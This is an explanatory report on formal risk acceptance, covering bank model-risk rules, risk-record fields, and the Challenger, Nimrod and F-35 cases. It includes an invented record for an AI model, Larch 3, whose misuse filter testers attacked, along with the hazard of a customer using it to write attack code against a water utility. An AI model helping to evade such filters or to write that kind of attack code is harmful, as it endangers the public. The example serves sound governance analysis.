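A bank could also ignore the guidance, which sets no enforceable standards, and it would not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". Regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. After a large loss, an examiner might still ask who had approved the model, but probably as part of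 a wider case against the bank.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank may also need it if its models are unusually widespread or complex. Within those limits, the guidance applies to all community banks, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied it.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, so a machine-learning system that predicts defaults counts as a model. A system that reads loan applications and drafts the bank's decisions probably does not, and the bank has to work out suitable controls from its general risk-management practices. Banks therefore get more official advice on approving a conventional default formula than on approving an AI agent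 that handles the whole application. In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the regulators would soon request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### What SR 11-7 had said

The 2011 guidance did not specify the approver's rank either. Boards were ultimately responsible for model risk and generally delegated the work to senior management, while the model owner had to make sure each model went through the bank's approval process. But the 2011 guidance was much more specific about what should happen when a model failed its review.

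If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid the model's use or permit it "only under very tight constraints" until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. If validation before first use was not feasible, for instance because there was too little data, the bank had to document this, report it to users and senior management, and compensate with other controls.

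The earlier text also gave risk-control staff the authority to restrict the use of models. They could grant temporary exceptions to the normal validation procedures, subject to other controls such as a timetable for completing the validation and a cap on the model's use in the meantime. A conditional approval could therefore expire. The 2026 text keeps limits on use but does not state that control staff may impose them, and it does not mention a timetable.

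The power to restrict a model matters because its users may have little reason to object to it. The 2011 guidance warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a mortgage team that earns bonuses on lending volume will soon notice if a model rejects too many applicants, but may take much longer to notice if it accepts too many.

The covering letter to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The full text also suggested testing whether challenge was effective by looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. An outsider can apply that test to the records. If validators have reviewed two hundred models and never changed or stopped one, either the developers are exceptionally good or the validators lack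 influence. The old guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the frequency vary.

Legally, the 2011 text was also guidance. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people considered it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and that examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law. A validator at a large bank could therefore point to the regulator when the business resisted. The new text still supports the validator's case on the merits, but the business has less reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

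### Britain, Canada and the European Union

The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It covers British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the regulator's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. That permission is separate from a bank's internal approval of a model. An amendment in the Bank of England's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarifies that firms do not have to meet the expectations in SS1/23 to get the regulator's permission.

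Each bank should sort its models into tiers by materiality and complexity. The tier determines how deeply validators review a model, how often they revalidate it and how often staff monitor its performance. The model owner must ensure that the model is in the correct tier, but validators should independently reassess the tier to guard against the self-serving ratings that New Zealand's 2014 process made possible.

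SS1/23 also requires the bank to assign overall responsibility for model risk management to the holder of a Senior Management Function, a post for which British regulators hold a named individual to account. This should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models. That person is accountable for model risk management as a whole, including effective challenge and independent validation, but does not have to approve each model. The bank must specify in its policies which committees or individuals approve models. The board sets the bank's appetite for model risk and should challenge the outputs of the most material models.

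The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) refers to seniority mainly in cases where something has gone wrong. If a bank corrects a material model's output by hand, the correction needs approval at an appropriate level, such as senior management or the risk committee. If staff use a model that no one has approved or validated, this counts as an exception, which should be temporary and have senior management's support. A flawed material model may therefore get more senior attention than one that passed its review. Unlike the American guidance, the principles apply whatever technology a model uses, according to the *SS1/23* summary page.

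Canada goes furthest in tying who approves a model to the model's risk. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), a model's risk rating should drive the "level of authority required to approve the model". The rating also affects the depth of review, the documentation and the monitoring. But the guideline does not take effect until 1 May 2027. OSFI had proposed giving institutions twelve months to prepare, and some had asked for three years, according to the letter accompanying the guideline. Austin and Ariganello (2026) explain in *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management* that the guideline will replace a 2017 version for deposit-taking institutions. The new version also covers insurers and explicitly includes AI.

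OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, lets each institution decide how senior its approvers must be, as New Zealand does for its public bodies. A bank might send models rated low-risk to a department head and those rated high-risk to a committee of executives. The approver decides whether the model suits its intended use and affirms its risk rating and the assessment of its residual risk. The approver therefore explicitly accepts the model's residual risk as well as releasing the model for use.

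The approver's rank depends on the model's inherent risk rating, which each institution assesses for itself from the model's vulnerabilities and its potential effect on the business. Residual risk is useful for reporting to senior management, but OSFI does not expect institutions to base a model's main oversight on it. In the US military's scheme, by contrast, making an accident less likely can allow a more junior official to make the decision. A Canadian bank that adds safeguards to its mortgage model should still need the same level of approval. This removes one motive for exaggerating how well the safeguards work, but it also keeps senior people busy with models that are already tightly controlled.

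Banks still have some room to choose a convenient rating. OSFI allows a bank to give a model a temporary rating and confirm it at the review or approval stage. If the temporary rating is too low, the person who confirms it may have no authority over the model at the correct rating. The independent reviewer can challenge the rating first, so a careful bank would settle the rating before choosing the approver.

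The guideline also lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if compensating measures are in place, or if the people involved with the model justify using it anyway. Under the second condition, an undemanding approver could approve almost any model. The bank must still record the approver, the approved uses, the limitations and the date of the next review.

European Union law specifies who must approve some bank models. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) governs the systems that banks use to rate borrowers when they calculate capital under the internal ratings-based approach. As Article 189 stood in June 2019, all material aspects of these systems needed approval from both senior management and the bank's management body or a committee it designated. Both had to understand the systems in general and the reports about them in detail.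 Senior managers also needed a good understanding of the systems' design and operation, and had to tell the management body about material changes or exceptions. A companion provision, *Article 191 Internal Audit*, called for an audit of the systems at least once a year.

The European rule requires approval at the most senior level for every material aspect of a model, whether the model is simple or complex and whether it covers a large or small portfolio. Who approves a model depends on what kind of model it is, just as approval for some of New Zealand's secret systems depends on the kind of information. A bank cannot avoid the rule by giving the model a lower risk rating, although it could still argue about which aspects are material. The regulation also specifies what the approvers must understand, which partly answers the objection that senior people sign for things they do not understand.

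### Where the size of the loan decides

The closest banking parallel to the military's tiers is in lending. A bank's board delegates authority to approve loans, and each level of staff may approve them only up to a certain amount. The following schedule is invented for illustration, and real limits and titles vary widely:

| Approver | Limit on total lending to a borrower with a strong credit grade | Limit if the credit grade is weak |
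|---|---|---|
| Branch lending officer | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Regional credit manager | $5 million | $1 million |
| Chief credit officer | $50 million | $10 million |
| Board credit committee | Anything larger | Anything larger |

A $4 million loan to a company with a strong credit grade goes to the regional credit manager for approval. If the company's grade is weak, the same loan goes to the chief credit officer. Approval limits apply to the total lent to a company because otherwise an officer who may not approve a $900,000 loan could split it into two loans of $450,000 and approve both.

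In this schedule, size counts for more than probability. Suppose a company with a strong grade wants $40 million and has a 0.1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, while a small firm with a weak grade wants $400,000 and has a 10 per cent chance. If the bank would lose 40 per cent of the money in either default, the expected loss is the same:

- $40,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 = $16,000
- $400,000 × 0.10 × 0.4 = $16,000

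Yet the large loan needs approval from the chief credit officer, and the small one only from the regional credit manager. This makes sense because a default on the large loan would cost the bank $16 million at once, and a default on the small one $160,000. The amount of a loan is also much harder to dispute than the chance of an accident. In the military's scheme, a slightly more optimistic estimate for a fuel valve could lower the rank of the person who signs for it, whereas a lending officer's optimism can't reduce the size of a $40 million loan.

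However, the officer may be able to improve the borrower's grade, which often comes from a model. If the model's grades are too favorable, weak borrowers look strong and their loans go to people who should not be approving them. How well the credit limits work therefore depends partly on whoever approved the model.

Banks have a reason to respond to greater risk with deeper review for models but a more senior signatory for loans. A loan has a clear maximum loss, and a senior lender can judge whether the bank could bear it. Finding out whether a model is wrong takes statistical skill, which seniority does not provide. But a model can put far more money at risk than any loan in the schedule. If the bank uses its mortgage model for 20,000 loans averaging $300,000, the model affects $6 billion of lending, even though a branch lending officer could approve each loan if the borrower had a strong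 grade. If the model understates the share of borrowers who will default by one percentage point, and the bank loses 40 per cent on each default, the extra loss is $24 million, as much as the bank would lose if a single $60 million loan defaulted.

The board's credit committee would need to approve the $60 million loan. The American guidance would call for rigorous oversight of the mortgage model but would not specify who should approve it, and SS1/23 would mainly require deeper validation and more frequent monitoring. From May 2027, a Canadian bank should also require approval of the model from a higher level of authority.

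## What should a risk-acceptance record contain?

A risk-acceptance record states which risk someone accepted, on what evidence, under what conditions and for how long. It also states what else the organization could have done and whether anyone objected. A Canadian bank's approval entry for a model leaves out those last two items, so an investigator could not learn them from the entry after a large loss.

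### What four standards require

The Department of Defense has the most detailed list of safety entries. MIL-STD-882E requires every programme to keep a hazard tracking system that records at least the hazard, the accident it could cause, the initial, target and event risks, the mitigations considered and those chosen, the hazard's current status, proof that the risk fell, and each acceptance. The contractor and the government can both see the entries. The government also keeps the system configuration and the documents behind each acceptance for as long as the system exists.

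*Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the package that goes to the official who decides whether a federal computer system may run. The package contains an executive summary, security and privacy plans, assessors' reports, and a plan for correcting known weaknesses. The official's written decision sets out terms and conditions, an expiry date or review schedule, and any events that should trigger a review. NIST (2026) updated its guidance on the security and privacy plans in June. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, such a plan covers the system's boundary, its connections to other systems, its data flows, and the people responsible for it.

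The other two sources are the certifiable ISO/IEC standards. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management system — Requirements* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 27001, requires an organisation to identify the owner of each information-security risk. The owners must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the remaining risk. In *6.1.3 (f) and acceptance by top management*, the consultant Leal (2020) argues that top management may accept the remaining risk on the owners' behalf, but clause 6.1.3 (f) mentions only the owners.

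ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent standard for AI, and India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under it, "the designated management" must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual AI risks. It does not specify a rank, so a developer could designate its chief executive or a team leader. Its clause on risk assessment also leaves out the step of identifying risk owners, but it requires the organisation to assess harm to individuals and societies as well as to itself.

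MIL-STD-882E applies where a defence contract includes it, and a White House circular requires federal agencies to use NIST's framework. The two ISO/IEC standards bind only organisations that claim to conform to them. In the table below, "required" means that at least one of the four standards requires the field from the organisations it binds. "Inferred" marks good practice that follows from the purpose of several standards but is not in any of the requirements described above.

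### The fields and the failures they prevent

| Field | Basis | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system version and use | Required: MIL-STD-882E for the configuration, ISO/IEC 42001 for the intended use | Staff apply an old signature to a new version or a riskier use |
| Hazard and people exposed | Required: MIL-STD-882E for the hazard and accident, ISO/IEC 42001 for the effects on people | The signatory considers only the organisation's own losses |
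| Risk before and after mitigation | Required: MIL-STD-882E | Nobody can see how much depends on the mitigations |
| Uncertainty in those estimates | Inferred | A guess passes for a measurement |
| Mitigations verified and mitigations only promised | Required: MIL-STD-882E, NIST, ISO/IEC 27001 | The signatory relies on a safeguard that nobody has built |
| Alternatives rejected | Alternatives required: MIL-STD-882E. Reasons mostly inferred | The signatory believes that no safer option existed |
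| Criterion applied | Criteria required: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001. Citing one in each record is inferred | Managers choose the threshold after they see the result |
| Benefits claimed | Inferred | Nobody can check whether the benefits arrived, or who received them |
| Concurrences and dissents | Concurrence required for Serious and High risks: MIL-STD-882E. Dissents inferred | An objection disappears before it reaches the signatory |
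| Conditions | Required: NIST | Limits on use lapse after launch |
| Expiry date and review triggers | Required: NIST | The acceptance stays in force after the facts have changed |
| Signatory's name, post and source of authority | Signature required: NIST. Source of authority inferred | Someone signs without the right to do so |
| Date and history of changes | Required: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 | Someone rewrites the record after an accident |

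The inferred fields are the ones an organisation is most likely to leave out, and uncertainty may be the most important of them. The minimum list in MIL-STD-882E has no entry for how far an estimate might be wrong, so a hazard rated Remote from ten years of flight data gets the same entry as one rated Remote on an engineer's opinion. If the form for the aircraft fuel valve had shown a range of, say, 0.3 to 3 fires per million flight hours, readers could have seen that it was unclear who should sign, because the signatory changes at one fire per million.

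The record should list planned mitigations separately from those already in place, because people easily confuse the two. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and shows whether the organisation has implemented each one. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, requires a similar statement but doesn't require it to show which controls are in place. The organisation must check later that its treatment works, but someone who read only the statement could not tell a working safeguard from a planned one. NIST puts unfinished repairs in a separate plan. If the official accepts a weakness instead of having it repaired, the weakness stays in the assessment report and staff keep monitoring it.

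MIL-STD-882E requires an estimate of how much each possible mitigation would reduce the risk. A signatory can then see, for instance, that a more expensive valve would have cut the risk tenfold. However, the standard's minimum list doesn't include the reason for rejecting an option. The ISO/IEC standards require reasons for leaving out controls, but mainly for controls in their own reference lists, which may not include the option that mattered.

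The record should state the benefits of accepting the risk alongside the criterion for accepting it. NIST's framework requires an official to balance security against the needs of the agency's work, so the benefits can decide the outcome, but it doesn't require the written decision to include them. If an official accepts a weak password system because pensions must go out on Friday, a form that mentions only the passwords omits the reason for the decision, and no one reading it six months later will know to ask whether the Friday deadline was real.

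Company lawyers may dislike the entry for dissents, because a written objection is useful evidence for anyone who sues after an accident. Some employees may also object less freely if they have to do it in writing. These are real drawbacks, but without the entry a signatory can claim afterwards that nobody gave a warning, and the objector has no way to prove otherwise. NIST's framework partly provides for recording dissent. It requires the decision to include any input from the agency's senior risk official, and a footnote refers agencies to White House guidance for cases where the signatory and the privacy official cannot agree.

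### Who signs under NIST's framework

NIST calls the signatory the authorizing official and the decision an authorization to operate. With this decision, the official both accepts the risk and lets the system start, which were separate acts in the metal press example.

The authorizing official must be a senior official or executive, typically one who controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. NIST wants the official's authority to be "commensurate with understanding and accepting" the risk. Budget control matters because the official can then pay for a repair instead of accepting the weakness.

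The official must also work for the government. A contractor may build and run the system, but nobody at the contractor may accept its risks. *CA-6 Authorization*, which reproduces a passage from NIST's catalogue of security controls, explains that authorization is a federal responsibility. The official accepts risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation, and a contractor's managers do not answer to the public for those risks.

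NIST sets a minimum rank but does not raise it as the risk rises. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a reference page for the same rule, lists the same "senior official" requirement for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency could therefore have one executive accept the risks of a room-booking system and a system that pays pensions.

The official may delegate almost everything except the decision and the signature. A designated representative can analyse the risk, propose a response and deal with the system's owner. Reserving the decision and signature for the official prevents the authority to accept risk from passing to whoever does the paperwork, but a busy official could still sign whatever the representative recommends. NIST makes the official responsible for reviewing the assessment reports, but a signature doesn't prove that the official read them.

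In a set of answers to common questions, NIST (2021) adds that a system's owner cannot also be its authorizing official, because that would be a conflict of interest. The separation is only partial, since the authorizing official may be the executive whose department depends on the system, and that person may want it running as much as the owner does. NIST acknowledges that authorizing officials may take too narrow a view of risks to the whole organisation, and has them consult the senior risk official before deciding, but the risk official has no veto. An agency that wants a second signature can use a joint authorization, in which several officials accept the risk together and which remains valid only while they all agree.

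An authorization normally has an expiry date, which the official sets and may bring forward at any time. If staff need to test a system in live conditions before all its controls are ready, the official can authorize it for only the length of the test and limit the users, hours or functions. NIST does not allow an "interim" authorization to operate, so a system cannot go into ordinary service before the final decision. By contrast, an American bank with an urgent need may use a model before anyone has validated it.

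Ongoing authorization replaces the expiry date with regular reviews. An agency may use it only after a full initial authorization, and only if it monitors the system's controls closely enough to keep the authorizing official informed. The official issues a new decision to mark the change and then reviews the risk at a set frequency. Some events prompt an earlier review, including a new threat, a significant change to the system, or the arrival of a new authorizing official, who must review what the predecessor accepted. This approach suits software that changes every week. Its weakness is that each agency decides how formally the official must confirm continued acceptance, so the confirmation could amount to no more than a click on a dashboard.

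If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official denies authorization. A new system does not start, and a system already in service stops. The official or the representative then works with the owner on a plan to correct the weaknesses. Officials can also withdraw an existing authorization if, for example, the owner breaks its conditions or lets the monitoring lapse. These rules explain the effect of a refusal more clearly than MIL-STD-882E explains what happens when the user does not concur. Refusing is still hard, because an official who stops a pension system, for example, will get complaints from pensioners.

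### An invented record for an AI model

The following record is invented, including the company, people, policy and figures. The company wants to release Larch 3, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Under its policy, only the chief executive may accept a risk rated 4 or 5 on a five-point severity scale, and the head of product may accept anything lower.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
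|---|---|
| System and use | Larch 3, build 417, with misuse filter version 12. Up to 2,000 business customers, through the company's own service. Excludes customised versions and release of the model's weights |
| Hazard and people exposed | A customer uses Larch to write attack code that shuts down a water utility. The exposed people are the utility's customers, who had no part in this decision |
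| Severity | 4 of 5: more than 10,000 people lose an essential service |
| Inherent risk | 1 in 100 a year. Range: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Source: the judgement of six specialists |
| Residual risk | 1 in 5,000 a year. Range: 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200. Assumes that each attacker gets one attempt |
| Mitigations verified | The filter stopped 490 of 500 standard attacks, and 90 of 100 from testers who had two weeks to study it. Accounts closed after the first blocked attack in 50 of 50 trials. Testers failed in all 40 attempts to open a second account |
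| Mitigations promised | An outside firm starts checking usage logs on 1 April. The estimates give no credit for this |
| Alternatives rejected | Retraining the model to remove the skill: perhaps ten times safer, but takes four months and makes the model less useful to defenders |
| Criterion | Policy section 4.2: at severity 4, the top of the range must be below 1 in 100 a year |
| Benefits claimed | Customers repair flaws sooner. In a trial, 12 firms repaired 140. The company expects $30 million in revenue by July |
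| Concurrence | Owen Pratt, head of security, concurs |
| Dissent | Ines Marlow, lead tester: attackers will open new accounts and try again. With three attempts each, the top of the range is about 1 in 74, which fails the criterion. Reply: the identity checks prevent second accounts, and condition 2 tests this monthly |
| Conditions | (1) No more than 2,000 customers. (2) Pratt's team repeats the second-account test each month, and sales stop if one attempt succeeds |
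| Expiry and triggers | 12 July 2027, or sooner if the build or filter changes, an attack gets past the filter, or the chief executive leaves |
| Signatory | Ruth Calder, chief executive, under board resolution 31 of 2026. Signed 12 January 2027, before launch on 14 January. Accepts the residual risk only. Release needs a separate approval |

A reader can check the arithmetic. The filter missed 10 of 500 standard attacks, or 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of 1 in 100 is 1 in 5,000. For the top of the range, the company combined the specialists' worst estimate with the filter's worst result:

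- 1/20 × 10/100 = 1/200

Marlow's objection uses the same figures. If the filter stops 90 per cent of attempts, an attacker with three attempts has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent, chance of getting through. Multiplying by 1/20 gives about 1 in 74. The release therefore meets the policy if the identity checks hold but may not if they fail, so Calder attached a condition about those checks.

A critic could still argue from the record alone that Calder decided wrongly. Forty failed attempts are not many, and a criminal with stolen company documents may do better than the testers did. The inherent risk, on which everything else depends, was also based on six people's judgement. If its true upper limit were 1 in 5, the top of the residual range would be 1 in 50, twice what the policy allows.

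### The same release, badly recorded

This second version is also invented. The company, the model and the test results are the same, but a hurried product team has filled in the form. The auditor has the company's policy, the launch log and the meeting notes.

| Field | Defective entry (invented) | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | "Larch 3 family" | The words cover customised versions, on which nobody has tested the filter |
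| Hazard and people exposed | "Cyber misuse" | The entry describes no accident and identifies no one who could suffer from it |
| Severity | "3, moderate" | Testers had described the loss of a town's water supply, which is a 4 under the policy |
| Risk | "High before mitigation, Low after" | There are no figures, no range and no sources, so nobody can test the ratings |
| Mitigations | "Filter, account closure, outside log checks" | The log checks do not start until April |
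| Alternatives | "None" | Meeting notes show that staff discussed retraining for an hour |
| Criterion | "Within risk appetite" | The entry cites no threshold, although the policy has one |
| Benefits | "Strategic" | Nobody could ever show that this benefit had failed to arrive |
| Concurrence and dissent | "Security consulted" | Pratt attended a meeting but never agreed, and Marlow's objection is missing |
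| Conditions | "Ongoing monitoring" | The entry gives no limit, no responsible person and no result that would stop sales |
| Expiry | "Until superseded" | The acceptance could last for years |
| Signatory | "Approved, Product Leadership, 16 January" | No individual signed, the post lacks authority at severity 4, and the launch was two days earlier |

An auditor should start with the severity and the signature. The lower rating moved the decision from the chief executive to the head of product, and the form does not show that the head of product made it. Under the company's policy, nobody has accepted the risk, no matter how good the filter is. If MIL-STD-882E applied to the company, the late date would also break its rule that risk must be accepted before exposure.

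The missing dissent is perhaps more serious than the other gaps. Many of those are visible on the form, but an auditor would learn of Marlow's objection only from the notes or from Marlow. Without that objection on record, the company had no reason to keep testing the identity checks that keep the release within its policy.

The product team cannot fix this by correcting the form. Under NIST's framework, assessors who retest a control add their new findings and leave the original results unchanged, and the same practice would work here. The defective form should stay on file as evidence of what happened in January. Calder would then have to decide, on a new record with a new date, whether to accept the risk from that day on, and Larch should be offline until that happens.

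## What has happened where risks were formally accepted?

Several faults in the invented Larch form have occurred in real acceptances, sometimes with fatal results. The most fully documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. NASA managers had formally accepted the risk from the part that failed, first at headquarters and then repeatedly at a much lower level.

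### The Challenger waiver that reached headquarters

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint against hot gas with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. When the motor fired, the pressure bent the metal parts of the joint apart, and the second ring could lose contact. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had warned about this since 1977, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

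Marshall's managers accepted the engineers' conclusion in 1982, after more tests. In December they reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R, where the R meant there was a backup, to Criticality 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive one failure and still end the mission successfully. The joint did not meet that requirement, so NASA needed either a new design or a waiver.

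NASA managed the shuttle at three levels. Level III was project managers such as Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall. Level II was the manager of the whole shuttle programme, then Glynn Lunney, and Level I was headquarters. According to the commission, Lunney approved the reclassification without convening the board that controlled the programme's requirements, after some offices at the Johnson Space Center agreed in writing and he spoke to Mulloy by telephone. Representatives of the board signed anyway. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, days before the next shuttle flew. Two other managers told investigators that NASA had approved it so that this flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied.

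The waiver therefore went to the highest level that any tier table would have required. But the joint had no dependable backup, and Headquarters signed believing that it usually had one. Lunney assumed that both rings would work except in the rare joints where small manufacturing differences added up badly. That assumption appeared in neither the waiver nor the list of critical items, and some of Marshall's own engineers disagreed with it. Weeks relied on a 1980 review, which could not have considered the 1982 tests behind the reclassification, and remembered the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

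### Six waivers that stopped at the project manager

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held its seal. NASA flew with that margin of about 5 per cent, and headquarters accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" before the next launch.

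The information lost detail on its way to NASA headquarters. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol warned in an 18-page briefing that cold made such leaks more likely. In February, headquarters received a one-page chart that omitted temperature and described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy more than two years earlier.

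On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The gas damaged the second ring too. Mulloy and a committee at Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which formally blocks flights until someone resolves the problem or shows that it will not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, six in a row before Challenger.

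NASA's procedures required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but Mulloy could launch without doing so. The commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, who had by then taken over Level II, nor Jesse Moore at headquarters knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. It concluded that no system had made it "imperative" for all levels of management to consider launch constraints and waivers.

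Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and lifted it. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint required managers to check whether the latest damage fell within past experience and to address it at the review before each flight. That is a much weaker test than the written definition, and as flights returned with more damage, that damage became part of past experience.

Even Mulloy's flight-by-flight check failed before the last launch. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the proposal, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. As a result, the constraint did not appear as an open item in Challenger's review,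 and the shuttle flew without a record of a waiver.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters predicted a very cold night at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, and their managers initially agreed. NASA officials on the conference call challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer, and a senior vice president asked the head of engineering to put on a "management hat". Four managers decided, without the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend launching.

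Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II, although his deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about the booster recovery ships and ice on the launch pad, but apparently did not mention the O-rings. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

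According to the commission, the people who decided to launch would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified to the same effect. Such testimony is weak evidence, because few officials would say after seven deaths that the warning would have made no difference.

Another warning that morning is a better test, because it did reach Aldrich. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told the launch meeting that it could not assure a safe flight because nobody knew how ice from the launch tower would behave at ignition. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle and recommended going ahead. Aldrich agreed. The ice played no part in the accident, but the commission called the decision questionable because NASA seemed to expect a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. It also found Rockwell's position ambiguous.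 Rockwell's staff never said "no-go", and a form could have required them to either concur or refuse.

Aldrich would also have lacked the strongest evidence about the O-rings, because nobody had assembled it. In their discussions that night, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. Of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damage, and all four flights at 63°F or colder had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

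- (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 840 / 255,024, or about 1 in 300

The comparison needed only a list of flights and temperatures. A reviewer who asked for that list would have been more useful than another signatory who had seen only the one-page chart.

### A safety case nobody had finished

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. He led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

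The Ministry of Defence had obtained a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before the accident. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The ministry's project team hired BAE Systems to write it, and the technology company QinetiQ helped check the work.

BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire in the part of the aircraft where XV230's fire started, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for signature.

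An RAF officer on the ministry's side, a wing commander according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, signed off the safety case without checking it carefully. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry had accepted the contractor's work with little review or challenge, and the inquiry complained that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "intelligent questions".

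It is unclear what the signatory accepted. Nobody had rated hazard H73, so nobody had made an informed decision to take that risk. The Nimrod kept flying with a signed safety case, and anyone more senior who asked whether it had one would have been told that it did.

A tier table uses a hazard's rating to determine who signs, so it does not help with an unrated hazard. One remedy would be to treat every unrated hazard as having the highest rating until someone assesses it. Under that rule, H73 would have gone to the most senior authority, along with the rest of the unrated 30 per cent. The number of hazards alone would have made it obvious that the safety case was unfinished.

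Auditors might not have caught the problem either. The inquiry criticised safety-case audits for examining how the document was produced instead of what it contained, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. It also criticised safety cases written to reach the desired conclusion that the aircraft is safe. An author who starts from that conclusion has little reason to investigate an open hazard.

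The wider causes resembled NASA's. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, an example of what Haddon-Cave called the "normalization of deviance" in a speech published as Judiciary of England and Wales' *Piper 25*. The phrase means that people stop noticing a defect that has not yet hurt anyone, as NASA did with burnt O-rings. Heavy use in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq further strained an ageing fleet. Meanwhile the ministry was reorganising and cutting costs, and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda", in the words of the inquiry chapter reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*.

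### The F-35 ejection seat

The third case concerns a risk that the US military rated, debated and sent to senior officers. In 2015, tests with mannequins showed that the ejection seat of the F-35 fighter could break the neck of a light pilot. Leaked programme documents, quoted in Roll Call's *F-35 Ejection Seats Could Endanger Many Pilots* (2015), gave the chance of death in an ejection at roughly take-off or landing speed. Two years later a further leak revealed a dispute about the modified seat:

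| Pilots and conditions | Estimate | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 136 lb, low speed (2015) | 98% chance of death if they eject | High | The services barred them from flying |
| 136–165 lb, low speed (2015) | 23% chance of death if they eject | Serious | The head of the programme accepted the risk |
| Up to 150 lb, some ejections from an aircraft out of control (2017) | 22 injuries or deaths across the fleet in about 50 years | Serious, though the Air Force's official position was Low | An Air Force lieutenant general accepted the risk |

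Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who headed the programme, signed a document on 14 September 2015 that accepted the Serious risk for the middle group and recommended that the armed services and allied countries do the same. Under the department's tiers, a program executive officer such as Bogdan was the right person to accept a Serious risk. He was also the programme's director, so he would have been the one to accept a Medium risk too. Rating the risk Serious instead of Medium could therefore add the users' formal concurrence but not a more senior signatory.

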